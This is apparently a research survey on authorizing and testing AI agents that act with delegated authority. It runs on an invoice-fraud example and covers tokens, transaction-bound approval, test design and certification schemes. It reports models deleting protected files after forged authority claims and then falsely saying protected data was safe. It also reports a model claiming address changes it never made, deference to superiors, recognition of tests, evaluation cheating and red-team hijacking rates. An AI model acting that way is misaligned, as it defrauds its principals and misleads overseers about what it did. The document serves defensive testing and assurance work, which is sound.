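| A credential works only for its own workload | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
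| Revocation promptly reaches every checkpoint | None |
| A complete log shows any tampering | None |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard meets all eight, and none fully covers revocation or logging. The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite scrutiny of the ratings. Some ratings do need checking. For example, MCP gets partial credit for revocation in a comparison of agent frameworks but none in the comparison of standards.

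To compare the frameworks, the researchers attacked LangGraph using a scripted stand-in for the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, so an agent under an attacker's control could use any tool it had. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add one. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens but had no rule for narrowing authority between agents.

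The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. At each delegation, it issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call without consulting the model. The broker stopped all four kinds of attack in the researchers' threat model, as well as 11 attacks on its own design. It rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

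In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average under the broker. With a single unrestricted token, it could take all 8,100 in the simulated environment. This difference mostly follows from the design, because the broker limits a sub-agent to its task and the simulated tasks were small. The forgery test is also weak evidence of security against determined attackers, because it used random guesses at a signature, which almost never succeed. A more useful result is that a stolen token worked when an attacker could present the victim's workload identity, which confirms that the scheme depends on something like SPIFFE being secure. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

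The broker suggests that engineering can do more about repeated delegation than Otsuka and colleagues expected, at least where one organisation issues and checks every token. Chains across several organisations are harder, because each organisation would have to trust the others' identities and interpret their restrictions in the same way. The broker does not address the gap in verifying intent, which is a different kind of problem.

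### Cases A and B in a correct implementation

Suppose the company implements everything above correctly. The agent has its own workload identity and a short-lived token that names both the agent and the finance chief, and the payment service checks each request. The thief's email persuades the agent in both cases.

| Check | Case A: $48,000 to a new account | Case B: $4,800 to a known supplier |
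|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent named in the token send the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the permission trace back to the finance chief? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the payee on the list? | No | Yes |
| Is the amount within the ceiling? | No | Yes |
| Result | Refused | Paid |

In case B, the token allows the change of bank details, so the change passes the same checks, and then the payment does too. Every answer in the right-hand column is also correct, but the company loses $4,800 because the agent used its permission for a purpose the finance chief never intended.

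The protocols prove the agent's identity and permissions to the payment service. They miss the false claim in the email because nothing in the OAuth exchange authenticates the email's sender to the agent. Stronger cryptography between the agent and the payment service would therefore not help the agent detect it.

The standard in *Delegation Without Trust* gives the same result. In case B, the agent stays within its delegated authority, uses no stolen credential and leaves a clear record, so the system passes. Yet case B fits the first threat on the paper's list, a confused deputy, where the agent "is authorized; the use is not intended". The broker blocked the attack in the paper's test of that threat. But the broker allows a hijacked agent to do anything within its narrowed grant, so the test presumably involved an action outside the grant.

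Bucci and Lu describe systems that act within their technical authorization "while departing from the intent of the original grant". They say limits on purpose apply to an agent as they would to a human delegate. By that measure, the agent in case B exceeds its authority as the finance chief understood it, though not as recorded in the token.

Adding the purpose to the token, such as "pay genuine invoices from listed suppliers", would not be enough, because the payment service would still need to check whether this invoice was genuine. If it relied on the agent for that check, the decision would again rest with the model that the thief had deceived.

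OpenAI's rule that untrusted content cannot authorize sensitive actions would help here, and Zhou and Zhang extend it to trusted sources. A trusted directory may identify a recipient, but it is not automatically authorized to approve anything. The finance chief would have to give the approval through a route that software can check.

### Approval for one exact transaction

With transaction-bound approval, a company requires a separate approval that is valid for one exact payment, rather than giving the agent a general permission and trusting it to recognise a real approval.

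Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a design for this. Software writes out the payment in a fixed format, including the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and period of validity. It then computes a digest, a short code that depends on every detail:

d = H(payment)

H is a hash function. Changing the amount by a cent, or changing one digit of the account number, produces a different digest, and in practice nobody can find two payments with the same digest. The approver reviews the payment and approves its digest. The system then issues a single-use credential for that payment only, and the payment service refuses any payment whose digest does not match.

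The design lets the agent pay on its own within agreed limits, but a new payee, a changed destination or a higher value requires approval from someone with independent authority. Case B involves a changed destination. Even if the agent believes the thief's emailed claim that the finance chief has approved the payment, no approval exists for the payment's digest, so the system issues no credential and no money moves.

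Suppose the finance chief really had approved $4,800 for this supplier before the thief wrote. If the approval were recorded only as a general note, the agent could still pay the new account. A digest of the approved payment that covered the account number would not match the new payment, because the approval was for the old account. If the digest covered only the supplier's name and the amount, the agent could change the bank details and reuse the old approval.

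Transaction-bound approval also helps when an agent relays the finance chief's message "looks fine, but check the amount". The agent could drop the condition and report an approval, but it could not produce the finance chief's approval of the transaction's digest. An agent with a false approval in its memory could not produce one either.

Zhou and Zhang's SUDP uses the same idea. A separate custodian keeps the agent's credentials, checks that the user approved an exact description of the operation, and carries out the operation itself. Transaction Tokens, which NIST mentions, carry information about a permission along a chain of services. Despite their name, they do not by themselves show that a person approved a particular payment.

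Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, which developed the protocol, and their paper describes an architecture rather than an experiment. The protocol's value for case B follows from its design, but how well it works in an office will depend on the people who give the approvals.

Blackburn and colleagues note that even ordinary dual approval can fail when the payment on the approver's screen differs from the one the system later sends. If the agent wrote the summary on that screen, a deceived agent could leave out the change of account, and the finance chief would approve a digest without knowing what it covered. The payment software should therefore generate the screen directly from the payment.

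Too many requests would also weaken the approvals, because users would learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares the problem with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. It mentions one remedy, "flight plans", in which a person reviews and approves a series of planned actions at once. But such a plan could not cover an account number that arrived by email after the plan was approved.

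Even a careful approval settles only one of the two false claims in case B. The thief says that the finance chief has approved the payment and that the supplier has changed banks. The missing digest exposes the first claim. But if the agent then passes the request to the finance chief, who believes the second claim and approves the payment, the digest will match and the money will go to the thief. The approval will be genuine, but it will prove only what the finance chief agreed to, so somebody still has to call the supplier to confirm the change of bank.

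## How to test an agent's handling of delegated authority

Suppose the accounts-payable company keeps a register of approvals that the agent can read but not change. The finance chief records each approved change of bank details there, including the new account number. To test whether the agent checks the register before acting or relies on the email alone, the company can send requests it already knows to be valid or invalid. The result will depend heavily on which requests the company sends and what it counts as a failure.

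### A test built from case B

The tester starts with an email that asks the agent to pay $4,800 to a known supplier's new account and says that the finance chief has approved the change. The test needs three versions of this request:

- In the valid version, the register contains a matching approval.
- In the forged version, the email is the same word for word, but the register contains no approval.
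- In the version with no claim of authority, the email asks for the same payment without mentioning the finance chief or any approval, and the register contains none.

If the agent pays valid requests reliably more often than forged ones, it must be using the register. Comparing the forged version with the one that makes no claim shows how much the finance chief's name increases the chance of payment. TAMAS and TRAP did not include this comparison.

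The tester can then vary six features of the request.

| Variable | Starting point | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Supplier's email | Chat window; note in the agent's memory; text returned by a tool |
| Claimed role | Finance chief | Accounts clerk; outside auditor |
| Number of relays | None | One agent passes the request on; three agents do |
| Credential | Approval for the new account | No approval; approval for the old account |
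| Scope | $4,800 to a listed supplier | $5,200 to a listed supplier; $4,800 to an unlisted payee |
| Expiry | Approval valid today | Approval expired yesterday; finance chief withdrew it an hour ago |

A request's credential, scope and expiry decide whether it is valid. Its channel, claimed role and number of relays change only how it looks, so each alternative for those variables needs all three versions. Trying every combination would take 972 kinds of request. Changing one variable at a time leaves 13 alternatives, and the tester can add combinations that seem especially risky, such as an expired approval that another agent relays.

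The scope alternatives are versions of case A, so the payment software should refuse them whatever the agent does. The tester should therefore log both what the agent attempted and what the software allowed. In one part of Leong's sandbox test, agents received instructions to delete files but had no permit to do so. They tried in 105 of 150 trials, and the monitor denied every attempt. If the tester had reported only that no files were deleted, readers would not have known how often the agents tried.

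The tester should also clear the agent's memory between trials. Otherwise, a forged request that the agent catches in one trial could make it warier in the next.

### Scoring the tool call

An agent's written response to a request is a poor guide to its actions. In the first version of the study, Leong asked GPT-4.1-mini to look for fabricated claims of authority before acting, and searched its responses for ten phrases such as "suspicious". By this measure, the model detected the fabricated claim in 98.7% of trials, yet it called the delete tool in 99.3%. Leong repeated the experiment in October 2026 and had two AI judges read the full responses. None of the 150 responses convinced both judges that the model had treated the claim as fabricated. Most had matched the phrase search because they denied that anything was wrong, often in the instruction's own words.

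Agents can also voice suspicion when nothing is wrong. After a similar instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubts about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

Agents' reports of their own actions are unreliable too. Leong's judges read 1,647 responses from trials in which a model had called the delete tool on a folder containing a protected subfolder. In 62% of the responses, the model reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected subfolder was safe.

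The score should depend on which tools the agent calls, and the tester has to decide in advance which calls count. Leong tried 50 wordings of a false claim on 29 endpoints. The original rule counted a deletion only if the call named the protected folder, which gave an average rate of 1.2%. Many models had instead named its parent folder, and deleting that would normally remove the protected folder too. Counting those calls raises the average to 12.9%, and counting every call to the delete tool raises it to 20.2%. Leong chose the broader rules after seeing the data, so the higher rates are weaker evidence, but the narrow rule clearly missed calls that mattered.

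If the accounts-payable agent changes the bank details, the tester should count that as accepting the request even if no payment follows, because payment for the next genuine invoice would go to the thief. The tester should record referrals to a person separately. Referrals stop the thief, but if the agent also refers every valid request, the company gains little from using it.

Tests of chat models cannot replace this kind of scoring. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* reports that Intuit researchers tested 13 open models in ten simulated jobs, such as coding assistance and printer management. Models that resisted general jailbreak prompts were, if anything, slightly worse at staying within their limits when using tools.

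### The authority-spoofing sweep of August 2026

Leong's sweep covered 46 endpoints from six vendors between June and August 2026, with at least 150 trials per endpoint in each condition. One endpoint returned only errors, which left 45. Alongside the forged order to delete files, the agent's memory held a record telling it to preserve them. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion.

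| Vendor | Endpoints measured | Deleted in 98–100% of trials | Deleted in 9–77% | Never deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 45 | 18 | 5 | 22 |

Most endpoints deleted the files either nearly always or never. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same vendor, but there were exceptions. For example, GPT-5 never deleted the files, while the later GPT-5.4 always did. All these trials used the same wording, so an endpoint's deletion rate shows how it responds to that wording, not to false claims in general.

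Leong tried five increasingly forceful claims of authority, 30 times each, on two models, and neither model deleted anything in the 300 trials. In a separate test, a different kind of attack did get past one Anthropic model.

#### What the claim of authority added

Leong warns against attributing these deletions to the claim of authority alone. The ten endpoints that received a casual request, with a reason but no claim of authority, carried it out in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them followed it more often than they followed a forged record, which they acted on in at most 40 of 150 trials. The set-up did not prohibit the deletion, so following the casual request broke no rule. Leong interprets the counts as a readiness to act on unverified material in memory.

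The claim had more effect when there was a restriction for it to lift. Leong gave three models a system prompt that allowed them only to read files, and a user then asked for a deletion. When a memory record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models called the delete tool in 53 of 150 trials. They never called it when a record of equal length gave a practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 50 of the 53 trials, so the effect was largely confined to one model, but it shows that even an explicit prohibition can fail against a false claim. The company should test its agent under the rules that will apply in deployment, including any rule that changes to bank details need approval.

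#### Why the test needs valid requests

An agent can also score zero because it cannot do the task. The DeepSeek model in the table made no tool calls in either condition, so its zero is not evidence of resistance. In a later experiment by Leong, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 authorized deletions with one arrangement of the messages and 26 of 50 with another. In a third experiment, all 500 of GPT-5.5's original trials ended in server errors, which the test software recorded as decisions not to delete. Including valid requests in the test exposes all of these problems, because the agent fails those too.

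A low score on valid requests can result from a flaw in the test. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 25 of 50 authorized deletions in Leong's sandbox, mostly because a limit on output length cut off its tool calls. With a higher limit, it completed 49 of 50.

Results can also go out of date without any visible change to the model. Under matching conditions, GPT-4.1 called the delete tool in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 16 of 74 on another, although both used the same model name. Test results should therefore include the date and, where the provider reveals it, the server configuration.

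### Measuring discrimination

An agent can reduce the number of successful attacks just by refusing more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates this general caution from the ability to tell valid requests from forged ones. The measure of that ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(valid accepted) − z(forged accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. In the underlying model, each request gives the agent some impression of how genuine it is, and the agent accepts the request if the impression is strong enough. Valid and forged requests form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres. A d′ of zero means that the agent cannot tell them apart. A second measure, bias, shows how cautious the agent is overall:

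c = −½ [z(valid accepted) + z(forged accepted)]

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests accepted | 95% | 70% |
| Forged requests accepted | 10% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 | 0.524 + 2.054 = 2.58 |
| Bias c | −0.18 | +0.76 |

Agent Y accepts a fifth as many forged requests as agent X, but it is worse at telling forged requests from valid ones. Fewer attacks succeed against Y because it is more reluctant to accept any request. If X's developer made X cautious enough to accept only 2% of forged requests without changing its d′, the model predicts that X would still accept about 81% of valid ones, compared with Y's 70%.

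The company might still prefer Y, because d′ doesn't account for what each mistake costs. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests to change bank details, of which 10 are forged, and each forged request it accepts costs the company $4,800. On average, the company would lose $4,800 with X and wrongly refuse about 50 valid requests, while with Y it would lose $960 and wrongly refuse 297. Y is cheaper if sorting out a wrong refusal costs less than about $15. The tester should therefore report both acceptance rates alongside d′, so the company can apply its own costs.

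The formula also needs an adjustment when an agent accepts no forged requests, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. The score then depends on how many forged requests the test includes. An agent that accepts 95% of valid requests and no forged ones scores about 4.0 if the test has 50 forged requests and about 4.6 if it has 300.

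### Pressure on answers and on actions

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this method to seven models from four vendors. In their first study, a model answered exam questions, and a scripted user then pressed it to switch to a wrong answer if it had been right, or to the right answer if it had been wrong. The wording was the same in both cases, apart from the names of any books the user cited, so the researchers could compare how often the model accepted a valid correction with how often it gave in to a mistaken one.

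The two GPT-6 models were best at telling valid corrections from invalid ones, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under each kind of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so it would have scored highly on a test that used only valid corrections.

More forceful wording generally had little extra effect, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. References that the model could not check had more effect. When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models changed their answers more readily, and four became worse at telling corrections from mistakes. The test for the accounts-payable agent should therefore include forged requests that cite a plausible approval number or policy document, as well as ones that sound urgent or appear to come from someone senior.

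Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to change an answer only if the evidence for the change survived a second look. When users claimed expertise, this cut GPT-6 Luna's rate of abandoning correct answers from 6.7% to 0.7%, but it also cut its rate of accepting valid corrections from 61% to 32%. Its d′ did not reliably change, so the instruction had mostly made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. A test that counted only successful manipulation would make the instruction look like a tenfold improvement.

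Their second study is closer to case B. In 30 fictional scenarios, a customer-support agent was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system note showed that the customer had entered a valid code. The user then pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing a source, saying that others agreed or repeating the demand. The researchers scored the tool call.

| Model | Changed the address without valid verification | Refused a verified customer |
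|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 960 each | 0 of 480 each |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 of 960 | 1 of 480 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12 of 960 | 242 of 480 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 77 of 960 | 14 of 480 |

The two smaller Ministral models are a real example of agents X and Y. The 8B model made fewer unauthorized changes than the 3B model but refused half of the verified customers. These counts give a d′ of about 3.3 for the 3B model and no more than 2.2 for the 8B model. In 96 conversations, the 8B model also told verified customers that it had changed the address when it had not called the tool.

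The 3B model was most vulnerable to false claims of authority. In the scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure, 45 of its 58 unauthorized changes followed such a claim.

Llama's results are the clearest sign that tests of a model's answers do not predict its actions. It gave up almost every correct answer under pressure but never changed an address without verification, probably because the system note explicitly gave the verification result. The scripted users never forged that note, and all 30 scenarios came from one template, so the study shows only that most of these models obey a clear and truthful signal. The accounts-payable agent has a harder task because it must decide to look for the approval itself.

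### Pressure from a superior, a peer or a client

In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (November 2026), Wang examined whether the requester's position affects an agent's judgment. Nine models worked for a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. In each case, a balance was $1.1 million lower than the audit team expected. Management explained the gap with two items of $550,000 each but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported an estimate halfway between the balance and the amount the team expected. The models reached that estimate in 371 of 432 runs.

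The engagement partner, a colleague or the client's chief financial officer then called the estimate too high or too low, without offering new evidence. In a control condition, the model received only a request to confirm or revise its estimate. Wang counted the model as yielding if it moved the estimate by more than $110,000 in the requested direction.

When the client's CFO asked for a lower estimate, which would have made the client's profits look better, the models complied in 2 of 371 trials. The partner had more influence over some models. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate for the partner in all 38 trials, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48. The six GPT-6 and Claude models rarely lowered their estimates for anyone, but they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% in the control condition. The rate when the partner asked ranged from 2%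 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a company cannot assume that a cheaper model from the same developer will behave the same way.

In some trials, the partner hinted at a promotion for the associate, or the CFO hinted at a job. Wang compared these with trials in which the same person added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The hints reduced yielding from 194 to 52 of 1,484 trials. Many models instead referred the matter to someone more senior. This happened in 611 of 742 trials when the CFO made the hint, compared with 40 when the CFO added the irrelevant sentence.

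Everyone in this study held the position they claimed, so the results are about deference, not detecting impostors. Still, the difference between higher and lower estimates suggests that the payments test should include false orders to withhold a payment as well as false orders to make one. It is also worth adding irrelevant sentences to some emails, as Wang did, because a forged approval makes an email longer and the tester needs to know that the extra text alone did not change the result.

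### What zero failures proves

If forged requests succeed at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is about 1%. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each forged request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

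| Forged requests tested, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials of the same wording are not. Leong's 300 trials without a deletion covered two models and five levels of claimed authority. For either model alone, the bound is 2%, and it is weak evidence about wordings beyond those five. In another of Leong's experiments, 10,245 responses contained no successful attack. Treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, but they came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, and counting each combination as one trial gives 4.0%. A tester who can run 300 trials will therefore learn more from 300 different forged requests than from 10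 requests repeated 30 times.

### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test. A thief whose first email fails can write a different one, and may learn from the agent's reply what to change.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack a red team developed against the same agent succeeded in 81%. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* adds that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated their attacks. The models tested are long out of date, so these rates do not describe current agents, but the jump from 11% to 81% shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.

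Later red-teaming produced a similar contrast on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long public competition against agents built on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks, and just over 60,000 of them, about 3%, got an agent to break a policy. The organisers used this data to build a benchmark of attacks, which had success rates near 100% against all the agents they tested. An average over all attempts can therefore look reassuring even when attackers already have methods that nearly always work. Some models are still more vulnerable than others, and NIST later found that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack than leading US models.

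Testers can automate some of the adapting. Leong used a language model to rewrite failed attacks. Within 50 queries, it found a wording that worked every time against GPT-4.1-mini with its strongest protective prompt. It found no wording that worked against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

The company needs both fixed and adaptive tests. A fixed set of requests lets it compare agents, or check the same agent after an update. In an adaptive test, testers who know how the agent works get a set number of attempts to defeat it. They might claim that the register is out of service, for example, to see whether the agent waits or pays anyway. The results should include the number of attempts, because "no successes" means little without it.

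The testers should also retest their best attack on new cases before reporting its success rate, because the best of many wordings may have done well by luck. In one of Leong's runs, the best wording worked in 3 of 5 trials and then on all 120 new tasks, so the small first sample had understated the danger.

### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may behave better in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* records that Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, urged NIST to help develop methods to address this "evaluation awareness" in agents. If an agent rejects 300 forged requests because they look like test material, the 1% bound applies only to its behaviour when it suspects a test.

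Tests of false authority can be easy for an agent to recognize as tests. The companies and people in them are often invented, and the email addresses in Basta and colleagues' scenarios used a reserved domain that cannot receive mail. The share of forged requests is another clue, since it may be one-third in a test but might be one in a thousand in a real inbox.

The company can make its test harder to recognise by using copies of past correspondence and placing a few forged requests among many ordinary ones. It can also run the agent in its normal working environment and have the payment software hold any test payments the agent requests. To estimate how much recognising a test affects the agent's behaviour, the company can give it the same forged requests in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If the agent accepts more of them in the realistic setting, the artificial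 test has overstated its resistance.

Asking the agent whether it suspects a test is less useful, because the question can create the suspicion. When Leong gave Claude Sonnet 5 a harmless note, it expressed doubts in 3 of 150 trials. When Leong also told it to look for fabricated claims, it expressed doubts in 101.

Agents can also cheat on tests, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a write-up on how models do this in agent evaluations. An agent with access to the company's files might find the list of forged requests, so the tester should keep it on a system the agent cannot reach. These precautions are unnecessary when the payment software checks the register itself, because it applies the same rule whether or not the agent has recognised the test.

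## Certification, audit and outside assessment

The accounts-payable company can test its own agent, but its bank, insurer and suppliers can't easily repeat the tests, so they have to rely on an assessor. Several schemes now offer certificates or reports that cover AI systems. Whether a buyer can take one as a sign that an agent handles authority properly depends on what the assessor examined.

### From a requirement to an assurance claim

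Suppose the company requires its agent to get the finance chief's approval before changing a supplier's bank details. An outsider still has no reason to believe that the agent complies. To turn the requirement into an assurance claim, someone has to settle six things.

| Part | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent as configured on 1 December 2026, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions |
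| Criteria | The agent changes bank details only if the approvals register has a matching entry |
| Evidence | Settings, logs, and the results of 300 valid and 300 forged requests |
| Assessor | An outside firm with no stake in the result |
| Opinion | The agent met the criteria, apart from any exceptions that the assessor lists |
| Expiry | One year, or sooner if the model, instructions or permissions change |

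A poor choice in any row can produce a claim that is true but not very useful. If the scope is the company's AI policies, the assessor never has to run the agent. If the criterion is that the agent stays within its permissions, the agent can pay the thief in case B and still pass.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme for agents, responded in July 2026 to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC writes that a certificate ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria, while deployment-specific assurance evaluates whether the controls for one defined use, as actually configured, are well designed and work. Neither guarantees safety, and the institution that uses the agent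 remains accountable for it.

### What four schemes examine

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Attack testing | Would it include a forged approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | Left to the organisation | Only if the organisation chose to test for it |
| SOC 2 report | The controls of a company that provides services | An independent accounting firm | Left to the company | Only if the company listed such a test among its controls |
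| STAR for AI Level 2 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire | A certification body, for the certificate | Not part of the submission | Not as part of the submission |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An identified agent system and the controls around it | Accredited auditors and AIUC | At least every three months | Possibly, as a form of prompt injection |

#### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

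ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI, not how any one agent behaves. An annex calls for measures to verify and validate AI systems, but the organisation chooses the methods and the pass marks. None of the annex's controls specifically covers impersonation or who may instruct an AI system. The company could be certified after testing only versions of case A.

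A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. IEC (2025) describes it as additional to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Those rules set a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a "new certification market". Better-trained auditors may ask harder questions about how the company tests its agent, but their audit is still not a test of the agent.

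The publishers have a commercial interest in the use of their standards. ISO (2025) sells the text of ISO/IEC 42006 for 159 Swiss francs, and BSI, the British standards body, also sells audits.

#### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Reports usually center on security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Neither has a formal expiry date, but customers usually want a recent report.

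The company describes its own controls and pays the accountant who tests them. The criteria mention penetration testing only as an example of how a company might evaluate its controls. They require the company to consider the potential for fraud when it assesses risks, but no criterion concerns someone who impersonates an executive to an AI agent.

Processing integrity is the most relevant category for case B, because it covers whether processing is valid and authorized as well as accurate. If the company included that category and listed the approvals register as a control, the accountant could sample past changes to bank details and look for the approval behind each one. This would check what the agent actually did. But if one of 1,000 changes was fraudulent, a random sample of 25 would have a 2.5% chance of including it. And if no thief had written to the agent during the period, a clean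 result would not show how the agent responds to one.

#### The Cloud Security Alliance's programme

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs STAR, a public registry where technology providers post evidence about their security. In October 2025 it launched STAR for AI and a mapping between its AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The Alliance requires providers seeking Level 2 to submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire. Level 2 therefore has the same limits as the ISO certificate, and the questionnaire adds the provider's own answers. The company could describe its rule on approvals in the questionnaire, but nobody would have tested its agent with a forged approval.

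The matrix calls for independent audits, not just a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* direct auditors to check the evidence from those audits, including tests of functionality, performance and security. The audits should follow a schedule based on risk and be repeated after significant changes, so how often an agent is tested depends on how risky its provider considers it.

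The Cloud Security Alliance is also adding an annex on catastrophic risk, in four phases between June 2026 and December 2027. It says the annex will address loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour, focusing on what people can test in production. Case B is a smaller, more ordinary failure and would probably fall outside the annex.

#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires regular attacks on the agent itself. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements, and six of them call for outside testing. Two of those six bear on false authority:

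- B001 covers adversarial robustness. Its suggested tests, which should happen at least quarterly, include prompt injection, jailbreaking and simulated malicious use of tools.
- D004 covers tool calls. Outside experts check at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorized actions, opens restricted information or makes decisions "beyond their intended scope".

A tester working through D004 would find case A quickly. Case B is within the agent's scope, so the same tester could miss it. B001 could cover case B as prompt injection, but its text doesn't require testers to include it. B001 cites NIST's 2023 taxonomy as an example of a list of attacks, although NIST published a newer edition in 2025.

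None of the 51 requirements mentions impersonation or false approvals. B008 recommends authenticating callers at the interfaces where other software connects to the agent. In case B the caller is the company's own mail system, which would pass authentication even though the thief wrote the message. D003 includes human approval for sensitive operations, the most useful safeguard against case B, but AIUC describes this as a "supplemental" control that applies only where an organisation selects it. An organisation can, however, name false approvals as a high-risk category of its own, and requirement C012 would then give outside testers a reason to try them.

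AIUC develops the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, which lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, says AIUC staff also help applicants close any gaps before the tests. Separate firms, including BSI, audit the controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says BSI's part covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. This division of labour gives some protection against a conflict of interest, but a test with forged approvals would belong to the technical part, where AIUC both helps the applicant prepare and judges the result.

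AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying heavily on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", because a gap in one method would affect every certificate based on it. A lack of tests for false approvals could be one such gap.

### Whether certificates reward paperwork

A common objection to certification is that an applicant can pass by producing documents. This objection has some force even for AIUC-1, since many of its requirements call for a policy, a plan or a record. A company with a well-written approvals policy and an agent that ignores it might do better in an audit than a company with no policy but payment software that enforces approvals. The applicant also pays for the assessment and has a strong incentive to spend as little as possible on passing it.

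Defenders can reply that some of the paperwork is necessary. A tester can't tell a valid request from a forged one until the company has written down who may approve what. Buyers also need a basis for judging products, and the usual alternative is the vendor's own account. dennisahking points out in *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?* that a listing in the STAR Registry gives buyers "a concrete signal" to use instead of vendors' claims about themselves.

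The reply justifies requiring documents, but not treating them as evidence of what an agent does. AIUC largely accepts this. It wants case studies of real deployments to show both how controls were designed and whether they worked, using configurations, logs and test results as well as written procedures. It also proposed that the Financial Stability Board tell banks that providers' certificates do not "by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured.

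A buyer can address much of the objection by asking for the test report behind a certificate. For the accounts-payable agent, the report should cover both valid and forged requests and state how many attempts the testers had. Knowing how many applicants a scheme turns away would also help. AIUC asked the Board to publish at least one example of a deployment that was restricted, delayed or rejected for lack of evidence, and certifiers could publish similar examples from their own applicants.

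### An assurance case for the accounts-payable agent

An assurance case is a written argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also explains how the evidence supports the claim, which is the part that most worries Richard and colleagues.

Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent acts only on valid authority. The agent is supposed to look in the approvals register before it changes any bank details, while the payment software checks only the amount and the payee. A short case might look like this:

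| Step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
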